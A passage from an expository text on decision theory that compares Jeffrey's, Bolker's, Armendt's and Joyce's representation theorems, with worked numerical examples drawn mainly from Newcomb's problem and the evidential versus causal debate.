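| Take both boxes | 0.05, $1,001,000 | 0.45, $1,000 |

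She no longer has to use the same probability of "box full" for every act. The proposition divides into "one box and full" and "both boxes and full", and no axiom connects their probabilities. The desirability of taking one box is the average of the first row with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the desirability of taking both is the average of the second row with weights 0.1 and 0.9. These are 900,000 and 101,000, as before.

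The agent would rather learn that she takes both boxes and the opaque box is full than that she takes only the opaque box and it is full. The same is true if it is empty. Savage's axioms therefore require her to prefer taking both. The averaging axiom requires only that the value of taking one box lie between 0 and 1,000,000 and that the value of taking both lie between 1,000 and 1,001,000, so she can value taking one box near the top of its range and taking both near the bottom of its range.

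The argument against the one-boxer under Savage's axioms relied on an extra act, Mix, which pays $1,001,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. The nearest thing to Mix in Jeffrey's algebra is the proposition "she takes both and the box is full, or she takes one and it is empty". That is just the proposition that the being's prediction is wrong. She doesn't need to imagine performing it as an act, and its desirability follows from the table:

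(0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.10 = 500,500

Mix ranks below one-boxing and above two-boxing. Savage's axioms required the reverse order.

Jeffrey's theory avoids other fictional acts in the same way. One of Savage's acts might give us fine weather if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. To rank it, an agent has to imagine that the coin controls the weather. In Jeffrey's algebra, the proposition "heads and fine weather, or tails and rain" describes a coincidence, which the agent can judge using her actual beliefs about coins and weather. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of the theory. The agent also doesn't have to rank a life insurance payout for her death in a state where she is alive, because "dead and alive" is the contradiction F, which is not ranked.

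The theory still requires a lot of the agent, who has to rank every disjunction in an infinite algebra and have probabilities for her own acts. In the example, her 0.5 probability of taking one box doesn't affect the desirability of taking one box or both, but it does affect the desirability of other propositions. If she were 90% sure that she would take one box, the desirability of "the prediction is wrong" would fall from 500,500 to 100,100. Spohn objects to such probabilities here, as he did in Luce and Krantz's theory.

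### Partition invariance

Jeffrey's formula gives X the same desirability however we divide it into mutually exclusive propositions, a property called partition invariance. Savage's formula lacks this property, since it favoured two-boxing when the states were "full" and "empty" but allowed one-boxing when they were "prediction right" and "prediction wrong".

With Jeffrey's formula, both ways of dividing Newcomb's problem give the same result:

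| | Full / empty | Right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 | 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 |

They agree because "full" and "right" pick out the same worlds if she takes one box, and "full" and "wrong" pick out the same worlds if she takes both.

Now divide the possibilities in a way that leaves the outcome open. Suppose the being has good days, when it is right 95% of the time, and bad days, when it is right 70% of the time. Four days in five are good, whichever choice she makes, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. Taking one box is worth 950,000 on a good day and 700,000 on a bad day, and

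0.8 × 950,000 + 0.2 × 700,000 = 900,000

Taking both is worth 51,000 on a good day and 301,000 on a bad day, which averages 101,000 again.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks every acceptable theory needs this property. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only if the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about. People never describe their decisions in that much detail, so they need a formula that also works for coarse descriptions.

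The property also lets an agent divide an act more finely without redoing her analysis. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses the framework for this purpose. An arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange, and both see "divide the orange" as a single option. Then they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the arborist values a division at 10 if she gets the seeds and 2 if she gets the rind, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Dividing the orange is then worth 6 to her. Once she distinguishes the two divisions and can propose the better one, she has an option worth 10.

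When acts and states are probabilistically independent, P(S | A) equals P(S) for every act, and Jeffrey's formula reduces to Savage's. For this reason, *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes the evidential theory as the more general framework. But this generality does not favour one-boxing. The causal theorist who gave "prediction right" a different probability under each act also got the same totals from both partitions, and Joyce's version of the causal formula is partition invariant in general.

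### One ranking, many probability functions

Savage's axioms yield one probability function, as long as each outcome has the same utility in every state. Bolker's usually yield infinitely many. To state the result simply, let the desirability of T be 0. Learning something she already knew is neither good nor bad news for the agent, so good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. If P and Des fit her preferences, then so do

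P_c(X) = P(X) · (1 + c · Des(X))

Des_c(X) = Des(X) · (1 + c) / (1 + c · Des(X))

for any number c above −1 that keeps 1 + c · Des(X) above some fixed positive number for every X. We can also change the unit of desirability, as in other theories.

Suppose someone's team is playing tonight, there can't be a draw, and she cares only about whether it wins. The first row below gives one description of her, and the other two come from Bolker's equations:

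| | P(win) | P(lose) | Des(win) | Des(lose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | −3 |
| c = −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | −1/3 |

For c = 0.5, the probability of winning is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the desirability of losing is −1 × 1.5/0.5 = −3. The agent in the second row is more confident of winning than the agent in the first, but losing would be three times as bad for her as winning would be good. The agent in the third row expects to lose, but losing would be only mildly bad for her.

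All three agents have the same preferences, because Des_c rises whenever Des does. Take the proposition that the team wins or a fair coin lands heads. Its desirability is 1/3 in the first description, 3/7 in the second and 1/5 in the third, so it always ranks below winning and above T. Any value of c between −1 and 1 works, so her preferences are compatible with any probability of winning between 0 and 1. The probability of heads is always 1/2, because learning that the coin landed heads is neither good nor bad news, so c · Des(heads) is zero.

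Schwarz says in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* that preferences determine at most the product of probability and desirability. In the table these products are 0.5 and −0.5, then 0.75 and −0.75, then 0.25 and −0.25, so the three pairs differ only in their unit.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. If we measure desirability in millions of dollars and subtract 0.5005 so that T is 0, we can apply Bolker's equations with c = 1. The one-boxer's preferences then also fit someone who gives the prediction a probability of about 0.96 of being right if she takes one box and 0.75 if she takes both, and whose desirabilities are no longer proportional to money. So we can infer from her preferences that she thinks her choice is correlated with the contents of the box, but not how accurate she thinks the being is. If "full" had the same probability given either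 act, two-boxing would have the higher average desirability, since it is better whether the box is full or empty. This holds for every value of c, because every description has to preserve her ranking of the four cells.

Broome explains why other theories determine probability and utility more tightly. Their agents rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, and these extra preferences let us separate probability from utility. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions with the probabilities she thinks they have, so her preferences give us less information for separating the two.

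The probability function is unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, since 1 + c · Des(X) would then be negative for some X unless c is 0. It is doubtful that anyone has such preferences. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so the game has infinite expected utility. Joyce takes this as a compelling reason to think that rational preferences have limits. Broome argues that the game needs artificial probabilities for its prizes, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't supply, so unlimited desirability is at least possible. But he also says it is unclear what makes a preference ranking unlimited in both directions.

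### Separate axioms for confidence

Ramsey and Savage hoped to show that anyone with rational preferences also has beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Joyce argues that this can't be shown in Jeffrey's theory if preferences are bounded. Preferences commit an agent to ranking two propositions a certain way by probability only if every probability function that fits those preferences gives that ranking.

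In the football example, "win and heads" is more probable than "lose and heads" in the second row of the table and less probable in the third, so her preferences don't commit her to either view. Nor do they commit her to a view about which of the two negations is more probable. She might think "win and heads" more likely than "lose and heads", and also think "not (win and heads)" more likely than "not (lose and heads)". No probability function allows both opinions, but they don't conflict with any of her preferences.

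Joyce thinks an agent can have opinions that her preferences don't reveal. Denying this would mean that someone with moderate desires can't hold opinions that a more passionate person could. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

One could instead prefer a theory like Savage's, which has a unique probability function, though Joyce calls this uniqueness "mostly smoke and mirrors". To compare the probabilities of X and Y, such a theory needs prospects A and B. A's outcome if X is true must be exactly as desirable as B's if Y is true, and A's outcome if X is false must be exactly as desirable as B's if Y is false. For a football match, sums of money might meet these conditions. But for the husband in Aumann's example, whose wife needs a dangerous operation, there may be no prize that makes her death as desirable as her survival.

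Joyce's own solution is to add axioms for confidence. The basic ones, proposed by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, require the ranking of propositions by confidence to be complete and transitive, with T above F and nothing below F. They also require, as in Savage's ranking of events, that X and Y keep their order when each is joined by "or" to a third proposition incompatible with both.

In 1964 the mathematician C. Villegas proved that exactly one probability function fits such a ranking if the ranking satisfies two further conditions. The first is continuity, which requires that if Y is at least as likely as "X₁ or … or Xₙ" for every n, then Y is at least as likely as the disjunction of the whole infinite sequence. The second is that the agent can divide any proposition more likely than F into less likely parts.

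Later work shows what happens when these conditions are relaxed. *Subjective inference* (2025) proves that if propositions can rank below F, there is still a unique function, but it may assign negative numbers. *Foundation for probabilistic beliefs* (2019) permits events that the agent can't divide. Among other conditions, it requires that for each such event there are enough less likely events to form three groups, each at least as likely as that event.

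Joyce then connects the two rankings. Suppose Z is incompatible with X and Y, and the agent's preferences are

Z ≻ (Y or Z) ≻ (X or Z) ≻ X ≽ Y.

X is at least as welcome as Y, yet adding it to Z makes the news worse than adding Y does. X must therefore be more likely than Y, which leaves a smaller chance of Z. So Joyce requires the agent to be at least as confident of X as of Y. He adds a mirror-image condition for an unwelcome Z and another for propositions she treats as impossible. Under these conditions, one probability function fits both her preferences and her confidence, and her desirabilities are fixed except for the unit.

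In the football example, one comparison is enough. If she is as confident that the team will win as that it will lose, then c is 0 and the first row applies to her.

This solution gives up on deriving the laws of probability from preferences alone. Economists who think only preferences are observable will find it unattractive, and *Decision Theory* suggests that this is one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey's work. Bradley stays closer to their approach by adding conditional propositions to the algebra, so that preferences again determine a unique probability function.

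### From desirability to choice

In the first edition of his book, Jeffrey told agents to perform the act with the highest desirability. This rule is evidential decision theory, which Arif Ahmed and others still defend. But it does not follow from Bolker's axioms, which require an agent's preferences between pieces of news to be consistent with one another. To conclude that she should one-box, we have to add that she should do whatever she would most like to learn that she will do.

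A two-boxer can therefore accept the theorem. She can agree that learning she will take one box would be excellent news, rank all her propositions as Bolker requires, and then take both boxes because taking one wouldn't put any money in the opaque box.

Broome describes the distinction as one between valuation and decision, and illustrates it with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her twin gets nothing. Suppose each twin thinks it 90% likely that the other will do the same as she does. The desirability of acting nicely is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Broome thinks each twin ought to act nastily, because she does better that way whatever the other does. But it would be better for her, in a natural sense, if she acted nicely, and she would be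 right to be pleased to learn that she was going to.

A government deciding whether to expand the money supply can be in the same position. If the public expects it to hold back, expanding creates jobs, and if the public expects it to expand, holding back causes a depression. So expanding is better either way. But the public usually predicts correctly, so expanding will probably cause inflation and holding back will probably change nothing. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives holding back the higher value. Broome accepts this as a judgment of which would be better, but denies that it tells the government what to do.

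An evidential theorist may think that this distinction makes no sense, and that if she would rather it were true that she takes one box, that is reason enough to take it. But she can't get that claim from the theorem by defining "prefers" as "would choose". Most propositions in the algebra aren't things anyone can choose, and a two-boxer's choices don't fit into the same ranking as her preferences about news. A two-boxer would rather learn that she will take one box than that the game is off and she will get $500,000 instead, and she would rather learn that she will get the $500,000 than that she will take both boxes. If we then add that she "prefers" taking both boxes to taking one, because that is what she chooses, her preferences become intransitive. A causal theorist will blame the definition, since it uses one word for two different attitudes.

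Joyce thinks Jeffrey found the right theory of rational desire but applied it wrongly to choice. On his view, an agent should evaluate each act on the supposition that she performs it. Evidential and causal decision theorists share Jeffrey's equation for desirability, and Joyce holds that they disagree only about what kind of supposition to use.

Jeffrey also moved away from the original rule. The second edition of the book recommended only acts that the agent would still prefer once she had decided on them, but this condition turned out to fail in some cases. In *Decision*, he questions whether Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. His example is the smoker who thinks that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose that 90% of people with the gene keep smoking and 20% get cancer, compared with 50% and 1% of people without it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she has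 the gene, the probability of cancer is about 0.093 given that she continues and 0.025 given that she quits. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting is then more desirable by 1.8 units. But continuing would be more desirable by 4.2 units if she learned that she had the gene, and by 4.96 if she learned that she didn't.

Jeffrey says that in an ordinary decision, the probability of each state given each act stays fixed while the agent deliberates, and only the probabilities of the acts change. The smoker's conditional probabilities of 0.093 and 0.025 both change as she leans towards smoking, because her leaning is evidence about her gene. If she became certain about the gene, they would be equal, at 0.2 if she has it and 0.01 if she doesn't. Jeffrey concludes that she is finding out what her genes have already determined she will choose, more than she is making a choice. He also concludes that the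 desirability of an act is a good guide to choice only in genuine decisions.

This protects the rule by excluding the cases where it conflicts with the causal rule. The defence is more convincing for a smoker who has often failed to quit than for someone standing in front of two boxes, who can surely take either one or both. Jeffrey notices the difference, and compares Newcomb's problem to Escher's picture of an endless staircase, in which every step looks possible but the whole is not.

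## Armendt's and Joyce's theorems for causal decision theory

A two-boxer can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, but the formula those axioms yield measures how welcome an act would be as news, which isn't how she chooses. Eells, who defended the evidential theory, complained in 1982 that causal decision theory had no representation theorem of its own, and so no guarantee that it applied broadly. According to Armendt, Eells also thought that even an ideal theory shouldn't demand judgments as subtle as those the causal formula requires. The formula is correct only for suitably chosen states, and to choose them an agent has to judge which facts she can't influence and which of those affect what she cares about.

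Armendt answered both complaints with one theorem. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, proved a more general theorem. It can yield either the causal or the evidential formula, depending on what it means to suppose that an agent performs an act.

Causal theorists wouldn't need a new theorem if the evidential and causal formulas always agreed for rational agents. Eells thought they did, because an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires gets no further evidence from her choice. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies with an example from Bas van Fraassen. Psychological twins face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may slip by deciding to do one thing and then doing the other. If one slips, the other probably does too. A prisoner may know all her beliefs and desires without knowing whether she will slip, so her act is still evidence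 about her twin's act, and the evidential formula can again favour cooperating. Eells and Elliott Sober answered that the more strongly someone expects such correlated slips, the less appropriate it is to apply standards of rational choice to her problem. Armendt thinks those standards stop applying only if she would end up doing the same thing whatever she decided.

### Valuing an act under a hypothesis

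Armendt's agent, like Jeffrey's, ranks propositions about acts, states and outcomes, but she also ranks lotteries over them. In the lottery 0.6(rain) + 0.4(no rain), she has a 0.6 chance of learning that it will rain tomorrow and a 0.4 chance of learning that it won't. We can imagine a powerful genie running these lotteries.

She also has conditional preferences, which are preferences for something under the hypothesis that a proposition is true. She may want to go swimming this afternoon, but want it much less under the hypothesis that it will rain. The hypothesis that it is snowing in Tibet makes no difference. She has these preferences now, while supposing the proposition, and they needn't match the preferences she would have if she came to believe it.

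A preference for one thing under the hypothesis of another is different from a preference for the two together. People want medical insurance very much under the hypothesis that they are in hospital with a serious illness, but they don't want to be in hospital under the hypothesis that they are insured. If both preferences were for being insured and in hospital, they would have to be equally strong.

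A preference under a hypothesis also differs from a preference between if–then statements. In an example from Lewis, someone wins $2 if a die lands on 6, $1 if it lands on 5, and nothing otherwise. Let X be "2 or 6", Y be "1, 5 or 6" and Z be "3 or higher". Under the hypothesis Z, X is worth $2 and Y is worth $1.50. The order reverses for the if–then statements if we count each as true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. "If Z, then X" is then true for 1, 2 and 6 and is worth about $0.67, while "if Z, then Y" is true for 1, 2, 5 and 6 and is worth $0.75.

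Let U(A, B) be the utility of A under the hypothesis B. In Newcomb's problem, suppose again that the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Under the hypothesis that she takes both, the opaque box is probably empty, and taking both is worth 101,000, as in the evidential calculation. Under the hypothesis that she takes only one, the opaque box is probably full, and taking both is worth

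0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000

So two-boxing is worth less under the hypothesis that she two-boxes. The same goes for one-boxing under that hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis: she takes one | Hypothesis: she takes both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 900,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Take both boxes | 901,000 | 101,000 | 501,000 |

An evidential theorist evaluates each act assuming that she performs it, so she compares 900,000 with 101,000, whereas a causal theorist compares the two averages.

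### Fishburn's theorem

The mathematics comes from *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility*, which Fishburn published in 1973. Armendt changed the axioms only slightly, but gave them a new interpretation, first in the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983). If B and C are incompatible, and x is any proposition or lottery that the agent ranks under both, then

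U(x, B or C) = P(B | B or C) · U(x, B) + P(C | B or C) · U(x, C)

If the hypotheses B₁, B₂, … are incompatible and together cover all the possibilities, it follows that

U(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ) · U(A, Bᵢ)

The first four of the eleven axioms describe what the agent ranks. She ranks every lottery over the propositions in a Boolean algebra, excluding the contradiction. She also ranks some of them under hypotheses, and all her preferences, conditional or not, belong to a single ordering. Each lottery involves only one hypothesis, so she doesn't have to rank a lottery between "swimming, under the hypothesis of rain" and "reading, under the hypothesis of sun".

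Two axioms generalize Israel Herstein and John Milnor's axioms for lotteries. One is a continuity condition. The other requires that if the agent is indifferent between x and z, and between y and w, then she is indifferent between a fifty-fifty lottery over x and y and one over z and w. This must hold even if she considers x and y under one hypothesis and z and w under another.

The next axiom requires that if she can rank something under each of two incompatible hypotheses, she can also rank it under the hypothesis that one or the other is true. By the averaging axiom, its value under that hypothesis lies between its values under the original two. If she would rather swim on a sunny holiday than on a cloudy one, she ranks swimming on a holiday that may be either somewhere in between. Another axiom requires that she prefer at least one thing to another.

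The last two axioms are structural. One requires that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, something is better under the first than under the second, and something else is better under the second. For example, she must value something more under the hypothesis that the opaque box is empty than under the hypothesis that it is full. A policy that pays $2,000,000 if the box is empty would meet this requirement.

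The other axiom concerns three incompatible hypotheses. If she values something equally under two of them, there must be something that she values equally under exactly two of the three. Suppose a friend will choose restaurant a, b or c, and she would enjoy lunch equally at all three. She can consider "have lunch, and pay the friend's bill the next time we eat at c". That may be equally attractive if the friend picks a or b today, but not if the friend picks c. Fishburn gave examples showing that the probabilities may not add up properly without this axiom, and that the representation may not be unique without the previous one.

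The lotteries fix utilities, just as a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam fixed the utility of Bangkok. These utilities then determine the probabilities. Suppose swimming is worth 10 to her under the hypothesis that the holiday is sunny, 2 under the hypothesis that it is cloudy, and 8 under the hypothesis that it is one or the other. Then she must give sun a probability of 3/4, because 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8. The axioms ensure that we would get the same probability if we used a picnic instead of swimming. There is exactly one probability function, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. Bolker's theorem has no lotteries with known chances to fix the scale, and usually leaves many probability functions.

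We can apply the rule to any set of hypotheses, even "she passes" and "she fails" for the student who is deciding whether to study. Earlier she gave probability 0.2 to passing either way, 0.1 to failing either way and 0.7 to passing only if she studies. If she is equally likely to study or not, her overall chance of passing is 0.55, and the values are:

| | Hypothesis: she passes | Hypothesis: she fails | Average |
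|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Don't study | 0.55 | −2 | −0.6 |

The averages are the same as before. In the original table, studying and failing was worth −8. Under the hypothesis that she fails, there is a 7/9 chance that she fails because she doesn't study, in which case she would have passed if she had studied. Studying is therefore worth 2/9 × (−8) + 7/9 × 1 = −1 under that hypothesis, and it is now better than not studying in each column. The argument for not studying used −8, the value of studying and failing, as the value of studying under the hypothesis that she fails.

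### How preferences pick out the states

To get from this rule to causal decision theory, Armendt needs a test for suitable states. The test is that once the agent has supposed a state description K, the further hypothesis "I do A" doesn't change how much she values A:

U(A, K) = U(A, A & K)

For example, "the box is full" passes the test as K when A is "take both". Under the hypothesis that the box is full, taking both is worth 1,001,000. Adding the hypothesis that she takes both gives her no more information about the contents, so the value stays the same. "The box is empty" also passes, with a value of 1,000 with or without the added hypothesis.

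The hypothesis "the prediction is right" fails. Under that hypothesis, she is equally likely to take one box with the opaque box full or to take both with the opaque box empty. The value of taking both is therefore 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. If she also supposes that she takes both, the opaque box must be empty, and the value falls to 1,000.

Now suppose K₁, K₂, … pass the test for an act A and cover all the possibilities. The rule gives

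U(A) = Σ P(Kⱼ) · U(A, Kⱼ)

and the test lets us replace each U(A, Kⱼ) with U(A, A & Kⱼ). Next, we divide each "A & Kⱼ" by the possible outcomes Cᵢ and apply the rule again:

U(A, A & Kⱼ) = Σ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) · U(A, A & Cᵢ & Kⱼ)

If the outcomes are specific enough to include everything she cares about, then U(A, A & Cᵢ & Kⱼ) is just the utility of the conjunction A & Cᵢ & Kⱼ. Putting the steps together,

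U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) · U(A & Cᵢ & Kⱼ)

This is the causal formula of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It agrees with Lewis's formula if the K's are dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the box's contents together determine the outcome. So if q is the probability that the box is full, U is again q × 1,000,000 for taking one box and q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 for taking both. When q is 0.5, these values equal the averages in the first table.

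The inner sum matters when the state leaves the outcome open, as it does for a smoker who thinks a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Armendt gives the pleasure of a cigarette a utility of 2 and cancer a utility of −1,000, and allows that a carrier may avoid cancer and a non-carrier may get it. If she has the gene, smoking is worth about −843.1 and refraining −844.9. If she doesn't, the values are −153.1 and −154.9. Smoking is better by 1.8 in both cases, so the causal formula recommends it however likely she is to have the gene. The evidential formula gives about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, so it recommends refraining.

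In most ordinary decisions, supposing that one performs an act doesn't change its value. The student values studying at 0.1 whether or not she supposes that she studies. U(A) then equals U(A, A), and if the outcomes are specific enough, the rule gives

U(A) = Σ P(Cᵢ | A) · U(A & Cᵢ)

which is the evidential formula. The theorem therefore agrees with evidential decision theory wherever causal theorists think that theory gets the right answer, and also shows when to expect disagreement.

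Eells's complaint about choosing states is weaker here, because the agent can find suitable states without a theory of causation, by checking how her own preferences respond to hypotheses. But her causal beliefs still affect the result. "The prediction is right" fails the test only because she values taking both at 1,001,000 under the hypothesis that she takes one box and it is full, and she values it that way because she thinks the box would still have been full if she had taken both. Armendt accepts that preferences of this kind often result from causal beliefs. The test is also only a sufficient condition, since states that fail it may give the right utility by coincidence.

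### Lotteries, and wanting what one supposes false

The theorem requires the agent to rank many artificial lotteries. One of them is 0.25(the White Sox win the pennant) + 0.75(the Cubs win it), even though both propositions could be true. Armendt notes that a small change to the axioms would remove such lotteries. But the ranking would still include a lottery between "I take one box" and "I take both", in which the genie determines what the agent does. A causal theorist can value this lottery by holding the contents of the box fixed, but an evidential theorist would first ask how well the being predicts the genie, as she did with Mix.

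Armendt admits that no human being has so many preferences, or such finely graded ones. The axioms describe a structure into which a rational person's preferences should fit, and most of those preferences are dispositions that would show up only if she faced the relevant choice. This standard defence of structural axioms works as well here as it does for Savage. Joyce, however, counts Fishburn's theory among those that obtain unique probabilities only by assuming an implausibly rich set of prospects. The axiom that something must be better under each of two hypotheses is open to this complaint. It is easy to satisfy when money can make up the difference, but harder if one hypothesis is that the agent's child dies.

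The theorem also relies on preferences for an act under the hypothesis that one doesn't perform it. One objection is that if an agent takes one box, taking both is impossible, so under that hypothesis there is nothing to value. Armendt answers that wanting A under the hypothesis not-A is different from wanting the contradiction "A and not-A". We often want things to be true that we believe are false. Someone can wish that Pegasus were alive and willing to carry her anywhere, and still wish it under the hypothesis that Pegasus never lived. A voter can want a candidate to win just as much under the hypothesis that the candidate loses.

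These preferences are not preferences for news. Suppose someone enters two contests with equal prizes and equal chances. Under the hypothesis that she is a finalist in the first, losing that contest would be worse news than losing the second, because she had a better chance of winning it. But she doesn't want the first prize any more than the second.

These examples make the preferences intelligible, and people do express them when they say "I'm going to take one box, but I'd get more if I took both". The theory needs these preferences because its test for suitable states is equivalent to requiring that A have the same value under "A & K" as under "not-A & K", as long as "not-A & K" has nonzero probability. So an agent who refuses to value an act on the supposition that she won't perform it can't apply the test.

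An evidential theorist can also accept all the figures in the first table. The axioms then require her to rank two-boxing higher, because the rule uses the same probability of each hypothesis for every act, as Savage's formula does for states. But she can deny that this ranking should guide her choice and compare U(A, A) for each act instead. Fishburn's theorem gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

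### Why Bolker's axioms don't fit preferences for action

Armendt later conceded that this foundation lacks some virtues of Bolker's, which needs no extra lotteries. Jeffrey and Skyrms had each adapted Bolker's theorem to causal decision theory in the early 1980s, but both took the dependency hypotheses as given. Armendt argues against the simpler idea of keeping Bolker's axioms and letting the ranking express what the agent would choose, with "take both" above "take one", on the grounds that such a ranking violates impartiality.

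Suppose the agent might find $1,000 in the street tomorrow. This is very unlikely and has nothing to do with the game. Consider three propositions:

| | Opaque box | Her choice | Money in the street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | full | both | no | $1,001,000 |
| Y | full | one | yes | $1,001,000 |
| Z | full | one | no | $1,000,000 |

She is indifferent between X and Y. Armendt says she is also indifferent between "X or the box is empty" and "Y or the box is empty". Impartiality then requires her to be indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z". "X or Z" means that the box is full and she finds nothing in the street, while "Y or Z" means that the box is full and she takes only that box. But she prefers "X or Z", because she is much more likely to get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes than by finding it in the street.

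The weak step is her indifference between "X or the box is empty" and "Y or the box is empty". If she thinks X is more likely than Y, the first leaves her a better chance of the million, so she should prefer it. Armendt sees no reason to doubt the indifference, but gives no argument for it. The conclusion is still plausible because a two-boxer's choices and her preferences about news don't fit into one transitive ranking. Joyce's theorem applies conditions like Bolker's separately under each supposition, rather than trying to combine the choices and preferences.

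### Conditioning and imaging

Joyce (1999) distinguishes two kinds of supposition in *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*. Indicative supposition never forces you to give up something you are certain of, but subjunctive supposition may. For example, you might see in the morning that the street is dry. If you suppose indicatively that it did rain last night, you still believe that the street is dry, and conclude that it must have dried quickly. If you suppose subjunctively that it had rained, you conclude that the street would now be wet.

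Conditioning represents the indicative kind. To condition on "she takes one box", we discard the possibilities in which she takes both, and scale up the rest in proportion until they add to 1. Imaging, which Lewis described in 1976, represents the subjunctive kind. Instead of discarding a possibility in which she takes both boxes, we move its probability to the most similar possibility in which she takes one. Her choice has no effect on the contents, so a causal theorist counts possibilities as similar when the contents are the same. The probability of "both boxes and full" moves to "one box and full", and that of "both boxes and empty" moves to "one box and empty":

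| | Before | Conditioning on one box | Imaging on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning makes one-boxing worth 900,000, and imaging makes it worth 500,000. For "she takes both", conditioning gives 101,000 and imaging gives 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. The imaged values are the averages from Armendt's theory, but we no longer need to value an act under the hypothesis that she doesn't perform it.

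Imaging favours two-boxing only with the right standard of similarity. Suppose we count possibilities as similar when the being's prediction is equally accurate in both. Then the probability of "both boxes and empty" moves to "one box and full", since the prediction is right in both. One-boxing then has a 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 chance of a full box, and we get the same figures as evidential decision theory. So the causal theorist has to build her views about what depends on what into the standard of similarity.

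Sometimes no single possibility is the most similar to the actual one, as when we suppose that an untossed fair coin had been tossed. Imaging can then divide the probability between heads and tails. Joyce notes that the imaged probability of heads is at least the probability that the coin would have landed heads, and at most one minus the probability that it would have landed tails. If there is no fact about how it would have landed, these bounds are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow the answer. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, argue that such suppositions should follow conditional chance, which would make the probability of heads one half.

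### Joyce's general theorem

Joyce writes prob(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C, and places three conditions on any way of supposing. The probabilities on a supposition must obey the laws of probability. prob(C ‖ C) must equal 1. And prob(X ‖ C) must be at least P(C & X), so that supposing C never lowers the probability of possibilities in which C is true.

Both conditioning and imaging meet these conditions, but conditioning is the only method that also preserves probability ratios. In the table, "one box and full" is nine times as likely as "one box and empty" both before and after conditioning, but imaging makes them equally likely.

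The desirability of an act on the supposition that the agent performs it is

Des(A ‖ A) = Σ prob(w ‖ A) · Des(w)

where w ranges over fully specific possibilities. Joyce's rule is to choose the act for which this is highest. With conditioning it is evidential decision theory, and with imaging it is causal decision theory. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls theories of this form "suppositional decision theories" and credits Joyce with unifying them.

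The theorem in Joyce's book has two primitives, probability under a supposition and preference under a supposition. Joyce requires an agent's attitudes under each supposition to meet the same standards as her unconditional attitudes. Her preferences must fit a probability function and a desirability function related by Jeffrey's equation, her confidence must fit a probability function, and her preferences must not commit her to probability comparisons that contradict her confidence. Joyce proves that if her conditional preferences and beliefs satisfy suitable constraints, we can represent them by utilities under each supposition.

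Confidence has a larger role here than in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose the agent cares only whether the box is full. On the supposition that she takes one box, her preferences, like those of the football fan who cares only whether her team wins, fit any probability of "full" between 0 and 1. We therefore need her confidence to tell whether she conditions or images. If she is as confident of "full" as of "empty" on that supposition, she is imaging, and if she is more confident of "full", she may be conditioning.

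Writing the causal formula this way also makes it partition invariant. In the earlier example, the being is right 95% of the time on good days and 70% on bad days, and four days in five are good. A causal theorist might try to average over the two kinds of day with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, since her choice doesn't affect which kind it is. But if she uses Jeffrey's desirabilities for "one box on a good day" and "one box on a bad day", she gets 900,000, the evidential answer, because those desirabilities still reflect the correlation between her choice and the prediction. Joyce calculates these values with imaged probabilities too. On the supposition that she takes one box, the opaque box has an even chance of being full on either kind of day, so the average is 0.8 × 500,000 + 0.2 × 500,000 = 500,000. The same method gives 501,000 for two-boxing.

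### A common foundation

Joyce regarded the lack of an adequate representation theorem as the main foundational weakness of causal decision theory, and it seemed to be a strong reason to prefer evidential decision theory. Joyce's general theorem removes that reason. It does not require Armendt's lotteries, and it lets causal theorists rely on Bolker-style axioms, as evidential theorists do. They must also accept the demanding assumptions of this approach, including a very rich algebra of propositions and separate axioms for confidence.

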